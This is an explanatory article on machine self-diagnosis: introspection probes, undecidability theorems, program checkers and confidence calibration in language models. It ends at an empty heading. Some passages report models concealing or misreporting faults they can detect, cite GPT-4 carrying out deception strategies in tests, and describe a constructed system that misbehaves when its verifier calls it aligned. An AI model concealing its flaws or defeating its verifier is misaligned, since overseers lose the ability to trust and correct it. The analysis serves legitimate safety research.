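# Can an AI system detect its own flaws? Machine self-diagnosis compared with human self-knowledge

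## What it takes for a system to find its own fault

Self-diagnosis means that a system detects and reports its own errors or flaws without outside help. An error is a single wrong output, such as a false date, while a flaw is a lasting property of the system that produces errors or unwanted behaviour. Engineers have studied self-diagnosis in computers since the 1960s. It is harder in a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, because nobody specified what each part should do. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the main example today. The question is whether such a model can reliably detect its own errors, dispositions and internal damage.

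A system's own output may not be enough to reveal its fault. Suppose a thermometer always reads two degrees too high. It shows 22 °C in a 20 °C room and 27 °C in a 25 °C room, so its record looks exactly like that of an accurate thermometer in slightly warmer rooms. Taking more readings or averaging them does not help. Engineers call this constant deviation sensor bias. *A review of fault types and analytical and hardware redundancy* (Domajnko, 2024) lists it among the most common sensor faults and describes it as difficult to detect.

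A second thermometer reveals the fault because the two readings differ by two degrees, but the difference doesn't show which thermometer is wrong. If both came from the same bad batch, they would agree and the fault would stay hidden. In 1967 Preparata, Metze and Chien studied the general problem by modelling a computer system as a set of units that test one another. In their model, a working unit reports its test results correctly, while a faulty unit may report anything. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) reviews the work that followed, including a 1974 proof that identifying up to t faulty units takes at least 2t + 1 units in all. Identifying one faulty unit therefore takes at least three, because with only two, each can report the other as faulty, and the reports look the same whichever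 one is broken.

Another solution is to build a standard into the instrument. *Progress towards in-situ traceability and digitalization of temperature measurements* (Pearce, Veltcheva and colleagues, 2023) describes an industrial temperature sensor with a tiny ingot of metal beside its tip. When the surroundings heat up past the metal's melting point, the ingot absorbs heat as it melts, and the reading temporarily plateaus. Gold melts at 1,064 °C, so if the ingot is gold, a plateau at 1,066 °C means the sensor is reading two degrees too high. The ingot might change too, but contamination of one part per million shifts the melting point by only about 0.001 °C, and the developers have so far found no measurable drift, even in harsh industrial use. An instrument can therefore check itself, provided it carries something that does not share its fault. It is much less clear whether a language model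 has anything like this.

### Three things to detect

The simplest fault for a system to look for is a wrong answer, such as the wrong capital city or an arithmetic mistake, where the error is confined to a single output.

A disposition is a tendency that shows up across many outputs. Belinda Li gives a medical example in *Introspective Interpretability*. A model tends to change its diagnosis to match the user's suggestion, even when the clinical evidence points elsewhere. In an accurate self-report, the model would state that the suggestion influenced its diagnosis. Someone checking answers one at a time could easily miss this flaw, because the diagnosis is still correct when the user guesses right. Finding it requires comparing the model's diagnoses of the same symptoms with and without the suggestion.

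Another kind of fault is damage to the system's internal computation, which may or may not affect its output. A stroke can cause such damage in a person, sometimes without the patient noticing. Researchers cause it deliberately in language models by changing the numbers inside a running model while leaving its input text unchanged.

Good performance on one of these targets is weak evidence of good performance on the others. A model could catch most of its arithmetic errors and still describe its habit of flattering people very inaccurately.

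### How a language model works

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers and mixes in information from earlier tokens, so "bat" gets a different meaning after "baseball". After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

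A neural network's weights are the strengths of its connections. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, so they differ with every input. A flaw is normally in the weights, but any sign it leaves while the model is working will be in the activations or the output.

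The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of training. In pre-training, developers have the model predict text across an enormous collection of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when a prediction is wrong. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on narrower material, such as examples of following instructions. Developers also often have people rate the model's outputs, then adjust the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. Training can also shape what a model says about itself, because the model produces those statements by the same token-by-token process as its statements about anything else.

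Researchers can bypass those statements with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one, they run the model on many inputs whose correct labels they already know, record the activations, fit the classifier to them, and test it on new inputs. The model does not change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, says this line of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract properties such as sentence length or syntactic category from a layer's activations.

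A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may still not use it. If a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there, because the probe may just be too simple to detect it. Most probes are linear, meaning that they only compute weighted sums of the activations, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones did.

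### Four steps, and how each can fail

Any self-diagnosis has four requirements. First, the fault must leave a trace, which is a difference in the system's activations or output that makes the fault detectable. Second, the system must read the trace, so that the trace can influence what the system says about itself. This step is called the readout. Third, the system must compare the reading with a standard for how things ought to look. Fourth, it must report the result.

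The biased thermometer fails at the start because its readings contain no trace of the bias. A language model could fail in the same way. If its training data repeated a false date a thousand times, the model may recall that date with exactly the same kind of computation it uses to recall a true one, and inspecting its activations would then reveal nothing odd. The model has a better chance of detecting a wild guess, because guessing and recalling plausibly involve different computations.

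A system can also contain a trace of a fault that it fails to read out. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show this most clearly in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave a model, OLMo 3 32B, nine short numbered sentences such as "The dog barks loudly". Without changing the text, they disturbed the model's activations at one sentence by adding a fixed list of numbers, four times as large as the activations typically are. Then they asked the model which sentence had changed, a question that blind guessing would get right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a probe to answer the same question from the activations just before the model replied. Because OLMo 3 32B has public snapshots from every stage of its training, they could run the test on earlier and later versions.

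Early in pre-training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe found the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were exactly at chance. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The trace had hardly changed, but the model had learned to report it. With random weights, before any training, the probe still found the sentence 37.2% of the time, which suggests that traces of this sort arise easily.

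The comparison favoured the probes, because each one learned from 288 labelled trials while the model had no examples. Nobody has shown that the model's answers rely on the same features as the probe. The result also depends heavily on the set-up. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed the finished model a few layers further in, its score fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. They had chosen the more favourable setting after looking at a range of them. Still, the early snapshot shows that a system's activations can clearly reveal a fault while its answers show no sign of it.

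The same gap appears, less starkly, for ordinary wrong answers. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, a philosophical paper on self-correction, Agolli (2026) reports that Orgad and colleagues compared probes with the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true. On one model and one set of questions, the probe scored 0.85 and the model 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong. Agolli concludes from such findings that information can be present in a system without affecting what it does, and can affect what it does without being available when the system assesses itself. For example, a model might drop a shaky answer under pressure because of an internal signal that its stated confidence never reflects.

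Even if the trace exists and the readout works, a system needs something to compare the reading with, and that comparison can go wrong. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined tests in which models detect tampering with their internal states, and found that the models could not reliably tell such tampering from changes to the input text. The models probably detect only that something is unusual, rather than that their own workings have changed. The problem is worse when the standard of comparison shares the system's fault. If the people who rated a model's outputs preferred agreeable answers, training will have pushed both its answers and its standard for a good answer towards agreement. Such a model might accurately detect that the user's opinion changed its diagnosis, yet treat the change as appropriate.

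The last step is to report the fault. A model may fail to do this because an earlier step failed, or because those steps worked but its output leaves out or contradicts their result. The second kind of failure doesn't require a human-like motive, since training that rewarded confident answers could be enough to cause it. Cases that look deliberate are also possible, since Keller and Eisenmann cite experiments in which larger models such as GPT-4 carried out deception strategies in test scenarios.

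A model that can't detect its fault and a model that conceals it look the same from the outside, because both deny having a problem. A probe can't distinguish them either, since both may contain a trace of the fault that they don't mention. The early OLMo snapshot, for example, had such a trace but surely wasn't concealing it. A better test is to change the model's incentive to report while keeping its information the same. If the report then changes to match the facts, the model had the information all along. The two failures need different remedies, because rewarding candour doesn't help a model that has no readout of its fault.

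Self-diagnosis also fails if the report is right but nothing read the trace. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because training taught it to say so. A true self-description is therefore weak evidence of self-diagnosis. Li proposes a stricter test, in which the model should describe itself better than a second model that has equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. Researchers call this advantage privileged access.

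### Scoring a self-check

Self-checks are rarely perfect or useless, so comparing them requires numbers. Suppose a model checks 1,000 of its own answers, 100 of which are wrong. It flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, 60 out of 150, or 40%. Most of the flags are false alarms because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, even though the check is six times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one.

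Precision therefore depends on how common errors are. With an error rate e, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{e\,d}{e\,d + (1-e)\,f}.$$

On a better model that gets only 10 of 1,000 answers wrong, the same check catches 6 of the errors and raises 99 false alarms, so its precision drops below 6%. A more accurate model therefore needs a more accurate self-check for its flags to be useful.

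Overall accuracy is a poor guide. The check in the table is right about 870 answers out of 1,000, while a check that never flags anything would be right about 900. The detection rate also means little by itself, since a check that flags everything detects 100% of errors. Most self-checks produce a degree of confidence, and someone then has to choose a cut-off. IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, which beat two human champions in 2011, rated its confidence in each answer and used the rating to decide whether to press the buzzer, as Stephen Fleming recounts in Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* (2014). With a stricter cut-off, a machine like this gives fewer wrong answers but passes on more questions it would have answered correctly.

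The value of a flag also depends on how it is used. Deleting all 150 flagged answers in the example would remove 60 wrong answers but also 90 right ones. Sending them to a reliable outside checker would require 150 checks and keep every right answer, though 40 unflagged errors would remain. Agolli gives a stronger example, with invented numbers. An agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, and its self-assessment is right about 920 of them. A separate process in the agent decides which conclusions to keep, using a signal that the self-assessment has no access to. The agent keeps 101 conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of them. Giving the self-assessment a veto would make the agent worse, even though it is right 92% of the time overall, because the veto would matter only where the two disagree. Agolli proposes that the agent keep the disputed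 conclusions and send them for verification.

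## What logic and computation theory rule out, and what they allow

The self-checks in these examples all make mistakes, and for some tasks no checker can avoid them. Alan Turing proved the first result of this kind in 1936. His result and later theorems like it are much narrower than the claim people sometimes draw from them, that an AI system can never know its own faults.

### The halting problem

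The halting problem is to work out, from a program's code and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later or might run forever.

No program can solve this problem for all programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a short version of the proof, which goes as follows:

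1. Suppose a perfect tester exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it always predicts correctly whether the program will halt.
2. Use the tester to build a contrary program. This program takes another program's code as input, runs the tester to predict whether that program halts when given its own code, and then does the opposite. If the prediction is "halts", it loops forever. If the prediction is "runs forever", it stops.
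3. Give the contrary program its own code. If the tester predicts that it halts, it loops forever. If the tester predicts that it runs forever, it stops.
4. The tester is wrong either way, so a perfect tester cannot exist.

The proof uses each tester to build a program on which that tester fails. No single program defeats every tester, because any program on a given input either halts or runs forever. One tester that always answers "halts" and another that always answers "runs forever" therefore cover every case between them, but it is hard to know which of the two is right about a particular case.

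### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to behaviour in general. A behavioural property, such as never outputting a password, depends only on what a program does with its inputs, not on features of the code such as its length. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

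Pérez-Acle illustrates the proof with a program that must never open a safe. For any program and input, we can write a new program that runs the old one on that input and opens the safe if that run finishes. The new program is safe exactly when the old one runs forever, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To prove the same for other behavioural properties, we replace opening the safe with a behaviour that changes whether the new program has the property.

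Some of these programs are easy to write. One checks the even numbers above 2 and opens the safe if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. The safe will stay shut forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not proved or disproved since 1742. Pérez-Acle ran tests of up to a million steps, and the program passed them all.

Rice's theorem therefore rules out a checker that always finishes, is never wrong and handles every program. It does not rule out a checker that stops without an answer on some programs, is occasionally wrong or accepts only programs written in a restricted style. It is also possible to check a given program on given inputs for a fixed number of steps by running it. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must use nearly that many steps on some programs, so this may be slow.

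A language model is closer to this limited case. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and the software around it can cap the number of tokens. If the length of its input is also limited, someone could in principle try every input. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes the problem decidable but not practical. An input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has roughly 10^301 possible values. For real models, then, the main obstacle to exhaustive checking is the amount of computation it would take.

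The theorem still allows a check to confirm some faults. Someone who watches the safe open has proof of a violation, but a thousand uneventful steps don't prove that the safe will stay shut. Pérez-Acle shows that for some requirements, neither a violation nor compliance can be proved in general. One such requirement is that the program eventually answers every request. An unanswered request may just be slow, and an answer to one request doesn't prove that the next will be answered. A system could therefore prove that it has certain flaws by finding an example, yet have no comparable way to prove that it lacks them.

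None of these results favours outside verifiers over self-verifiers. The tester in Turing's proof is an outside program with full access to the code and unlimited time, and it still fails. An outsider may have better information or different blind spots, but those advantages are unrelated to the halting problem. The hard cases may also be rare. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstruction comes from deliberately constructed programs, not typical ones.

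### Why a system's proof of its own consistency is no evidence

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a machine to check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

A system's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. Suppose it proves both "P" and "not P". From "P" it can derive "P or Q" for any statement Q. From "P or Q" and "not P" it can then derive Q, which could be "1 = 2" or "this system is consistent". For the systems Gödel's theorem covers, a proof of their own consistency would show that they are inconsistent.

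A stronger system can sometimes supply the missing proof. For example, standard set theory proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but this only helps someone who already trusts set theory.

Gödel's theorem does not apply directly to a language model, because a language model is not a formal system. It doesn't derive its statements from axioms, and it can contradict itself without going on to assert everything. But the lesson about evidence still applies, so a model's claim to be reliable is evidence only to the extent that an unreliable model would be less likely to make it. Asking people whether they are honest tells you almost nothing for the same reason, since honest people and liars will both say yes.

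### When judging an answer is harder than producing it

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, studied problems such as reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements, as a medical scanner does. They proved that an accurate neural network can exist for such a problem even though no training algorithm can find it.

The 2021 preprint *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* states the claim precisely, in digits of accuracy. For example, on some problems no training algorithm, randomized or not, can produce a network correct to six digits with probability above 1/2. Some algorithm can reach five digits on these problems, but it may need arbitrarily many training examples. Another can reach four digits with no more examples than a limit fixed in advance. The same pattern holds for any number of digits above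 two.

The result depends on the algorithm receiving only approximations of the true data, though these can be arbitrarily close. It also covers only certain problems. The preprint describes an algorithm that does compute accurate and stable networks under conditions typical in magnetic resonance imaging.

In its press release on this work, the University of Cambridge added that it is sometimes harder for an AI system to realise that it is making a mistake than to produce a correct result. The theorem just described is about building a network, not recognising its errors, so the formal basis for this claim is a related paper, *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (2021). In it, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić proved that for some problems, computing an "exit flag", a yes-or-no signal of whether an algorithm's answer is correct, is strictly harder than computing the answer to a given number of digits.

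This seeming paradox can arise because a problem may have several right answers, so a proposed answer can differ from a known right answer and still be right. The following example is simplified from Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*.

A patient needs one unit of a drug as quickly as possible, and two treatments are available. The first delivers exactly 1/2 unit per second. The second delivers at least 1/2, but the exact rate comes from a computer program that calculates it to any precision requested. Finding a best schedule is easy, because using only the second treatment is always best. Suppose someone instead proposes using only the first treatment, for two seconds. This is equally fast if the second rate is exactly 1/2, and slower otherwise. The program may have printed 0.5 followed by a million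 zeros, but the next digit could still be a 1. Reading its code doesn't always help, because someone could have written it to print zeros until some other program halts and then print a 1. So no procedure can judge the proposal correctly in every case.

If the second rate is only slightly above 1/2, the proposed schedule takes only slightly longer than the best one. It still counts as wrong because Bastounis and colleagues measure how far a schedule is from the nearest best schedule, not how much extra time it takes.

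### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

Bastounis and colleagues used problems of this kind to prove a broader result about consistent reasoning, which they define as answering a problem correctly however it is worded. In the theorem, the different wordings are different computer programs that describe the same numbers.

Researchers have proved that, for certain collections of problems, some AI system answers every problem correctly if each has only one permitted wording. But any system that accepts every wording of these problems and always gives an answer will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. Given the system's code, the researchers can write a question that it gets wrong. If the code is in MATLAB, the question is at most 3,300 characters longer than the code.

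Any checker of such a system's answers that always finishes will itself be wrong infinitely often, even if someone shows it a correct solution. Random guessing doesn't help, because no randomised checker can be right with probability above 1/2 on every input. A system can also correctly answer at least one problem whose answer nobody can prove from the standard axioms of mathematics.

A system can avoid this limit if it is allowed to abstain. Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system exists which takes a problem and a time limit, and either gives a correct answer with a proof or replies "I don't know". Given enough time, it will answer any problem that has only one solution, but it will always reply "I don't know" to a problem that has several.

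They define the system's "I don't know" function as 1 for questions it eventually answers and 0 for those it never does. As with halting, waiting for an answer can confirm a 1, but no amount of waiting can confirm a 0. The system needs a time limit because no program could work out in advance exactly which questions the system will never answer.

The theorem does not support Bastounis and colleagues' conclusion that an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as capable as a human, cannot be "almost sure" of its answers. It rules out a checker that is right more than half the time on every possible input, including inputs built to defeat it. A checker could still be right on 95% of the questions people actually ask. The paradox also depends on describing numbers by programs. If the question states the two rates as fractions, anyone can compare them and find every best schedule.

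### Does it follow that nobody can verify alignment?

An AI system is aligned if it does what its developers intended. Several recent papers use these theorems to argue that nobody can verify a system's alignment, and each argument depends mostly on one premise.

Melo and colleagues imagine a verifier that takes any AI system's code and reports whether all its outputs would be acceptable. They then build a system that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned". This is the same construction as Turing's contrary program. The argument assumes that the verifier must handle every possible system, but developers need to verify only the one they have built, and they can choose to build one that is easier to verify.

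Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, or adding a filter that replaces every unacceptable output with a harmless one. The filter works for any system that halts, provided someone can write a program that recognises unacceptable outputs. Nobody knows how to write that program for most things people want from an AI system.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finite systems do not escape the problem. He concedes that checking one fixed finite system is decidable, but says that checking a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations is not. He justifies considering all configurations by arguing that a general AI system will modify itself, so a guarantee has to cover whatever it becomes next.

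His theorem about self-modification does not support this as strongly as he claims. He concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system will be safe after its next modification, even if the system is known to be safe now. In his example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the modification removes every output except the one for input 0. The modified program is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidable question in the example is whether the original program was safe, and his conclusion assumes the answer is known.

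In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider an AI system that checks whether programs always halt and may answer "don't know". In the simplest case, they give it a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the checker reports "always halts", and otherwise stops. An accurate checker can never report "always halts" here, because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore stops. People who trust the checker can prove this by the same reasoning, but the checker cannot report it.

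Panigrahy and Sharan conclude from this that an accurate and trusted system cannot reason at human level. But they define human level as matching people on every case that people can prove, so a system falls short if it fails on one contrived program. The human proof also assumes that the checker is accurate, and a person would face the same problem with a program that loops if she certifies it. The result does show that a checker can become inaccurate by assuming that it is accurate. If it used that assumption to conclude and report "always halts", the report would be false.

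*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of impossibility theorems and concludes that the ones based on logic rule out 100% guarantees of security. That holds for methods meant to cover every system, but people do prove properties of particular programs. The survey also proposes a new limit on how self-aware an agent can be, but gives only a sketch of a proof.

### Checks that provably work

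In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a more modest goal in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Their program checker checks a program's answer to a single question from the user, rather than whether the program is correct on every input. It may run the program on other questions to do so. The checker almost certainly accepts the answer if the program is correct on every input, and almost certainly reports a bug if that answer is wrong. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker's own work to take much less time than solving the problem, so that it couldn't simply repeat the calculation, perhaps with the same bug.

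One of their checkers tests programs that compare networks of points and lines. If a program reports that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other, the checker picks one at random, shuffles its labels and runs the program to see whether the shuffled network matches the first network. If the two networks are different, a correct program will answer "yes" when the checker picked the first and "no" when it picked the second. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue about which one the checker picked, so the program will be wrong half the time. Repeating the test exposes the false report, even though the checker can't solve the original problem.

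Rūsiņš Freivalds had already found an even simpler check in 1977, for multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers in this case. Suppose a program receives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and returns}\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry should be 50. A program can check C without multiplying A by B. It picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two must match.

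With r = (1, 1), B times r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). C times r is (41, 94), so C is not the product of A and B. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the test misses the error. Of the four possible values of r, the two that end in 1 reveal the error.

Each test catches a wrong product with probability at least 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. To see why, let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry somewhere. Fix every number in r except the one that multiplies this entry. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the total for the row, so at most one of the two choices can make the total zero and hide the error. After 20 independent tests, the probability of missing a wrong product is at most

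$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

which is below one in a million. The guarantee holds for any wrong product, even one designed to slip through, as long as the random columns are chosen afterwards. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method of multiplying takes a billion multiplications. Twenty tests take about 60 million.

In 1990 Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* how some programs can even be used to correct themselves. Suppose a program should multiply numbers by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101, but it gives wrong answers for 5% of inputs, including 20. A user can pick a random number, such as 33, and run the program on 20 + 33 = 53 and on 33. Subtracting the second answer, 29, from the first, 68, gives 39, the correct answer for 20. Each of the two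 inputs is random on its own, so the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 10%. Taking the majority result of 11 such attempts reduces the risk to about 3 in 10,000.

They also showed how to test whether a program is accurate enough for this to work. One test checks that its answers for two random numbers add up to its answer for their sum, again taking remainders. A program that multiplied by 8 instead of 7 would pass every time, because its answers are consistently wrong, like the biased thermometer's. A second test catches this error by using a known value. The answers for a random number and the next number up should differ by 7, but this program's answers differ by 8.

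All these methods need an exact specification of a correct answer and a check that is simpler than the task. Matrix multiplication has both, but medical diagnosis usually has neither, because no formula defines the right diagnosis and checking one may take as much expertise as making it. Language models that check their own reasoning have the same difficulty when a question has no quick, exact test.

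## Judging whether an answer is right: confidence and its limits

Without such a test, a self-check can only give a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Researchers get this estimate in four main ways.

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its own tokens. If a model writes "Canberra" as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is the probability of producing that exact text, not the probability that the text is true, so a model that sometimes writes "It's Canberra" instead will look less confident than it is. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model whether an answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next token.

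Many companies don't disclose token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. That number may reflect how people usually talk about confidence more than anything about the answer.

Another method is to ask the same question several times. The software picks tokens partly at random, so a model that is guessing will often give different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, but even someone who didn't know that could tell from the different answers that the model was guessing.

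Finally, researchers can train a probe on the model's activations, using answers that they have marked right or wrong.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bands of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

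$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

Here n is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in band b.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) applied this to unsolved mathematics in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed 13 conjectures, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was defective. The model solved nine of the remaining 87.

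| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 | 23.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 | 12.4 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 | 10.7 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 | 4.1 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 90.0 | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to 51.3 points before rounding, which is a very large error. The design probably increased it, because a model that picks the problems it predicts it will solve tends to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated.

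### Knowing which answers are wrong

A model can be well calibrated without being able to identify its wrong answers. If it gets 80% of questions right and states 80% confidence every time, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. Finding them requires discrimination, the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The conjecture study shows the opposite combination, with very poor calibration but some discrimination. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. If we pick one solved and one unsolved conjecture at random, the solved one has the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing scores 50%. A mathematician could use the model's probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first,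 though the 71% is a rough estimate because it is based on only nine successes.

Psychologists have a related measure for yes-or-no judgements, called type-2 d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Answering a question is a type-1 task, and judging one's own answer is a type-2 task. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, applied the measure to language models by asking each trivia question in one conversation and "Do you know the answer to the following question?" in another. Cognizant AI Lab's *Training Metacognition in Language Models with Evolution Strategies* (2026) gives the example of a model that names New York as the capital of the United States but also claims to know the capital.

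Let h be the share of correctly answered questions for which the model claims to know the answer, and f the share of wrongly answered questions for which it makes the same claim. Then

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If the model claims knowledge equally often whether it is right or wrong, d′ is 0. Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect.

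The figures they report for GPT 5.2 imply that it claimed to know the answer to 95.3% of the questions it got right and 76.8% of those it got wrong, so

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = \Phi^{-1}(0.953) - \Phi^{-1}(0.768) \approx 0.94.$$

It therefore flagged only 23% of its wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.68. Gemini's claims about what it knew matched its results on 90.7% of questions, but it answered 92.7% correctly, so claiming to know every answer would have matched more often. The same is true of the other two models.

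Park and colleagues also tested whether improving a model's calibration improves its discrimination. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, with an existing calibration method. Its ECE fell from 80.4% to 7.8%, but its d′ rose only from 0.20 to 0.43. The model had mostly learned to be less confident overall, rather than less confident specifically when it was wrong.

### From "mostly know" to current models

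*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar models were poorly calibrated when answering questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues reported a more optimistic result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that models contain useful information about what they know and can express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. They measured the probability a model gave to its own answer being correct, and the probability that it knew the answer to a question at all. They usually obtained the second probability by adding a trained classifier to the model, so this part of the result doesn't show that a model can report its own knowledge unaided.

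Current models still give mixed results. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for *ConfidenceBench* and put them to 15 models three times each. They scored the models' stated percentages with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

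The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration and discrimination. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so its better score of 0.103 shows some discrimination. But a quarter of the questions were designed to be unknowable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can give low confidence to such a question just by recognising its type, without detecting anything about its own answer.

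A model's calibration also varies widely between tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, a gap of 16 points. The gap was 51 points for the Ultra version on open conjectures. It was only one point in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, where Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the simpler version of the question-answering test but underconfident on Lee's task, with 94% accuracy and 67% average confidence. Users therefore can't correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed number of points.

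Lee's study also shows that a model's average confidence can be reasonable even when its confidence in individual answers is a poor guide to whether they are right. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with being right. The study used only three texts, so it can't show how common this is.

### Why training can reward confident guessing

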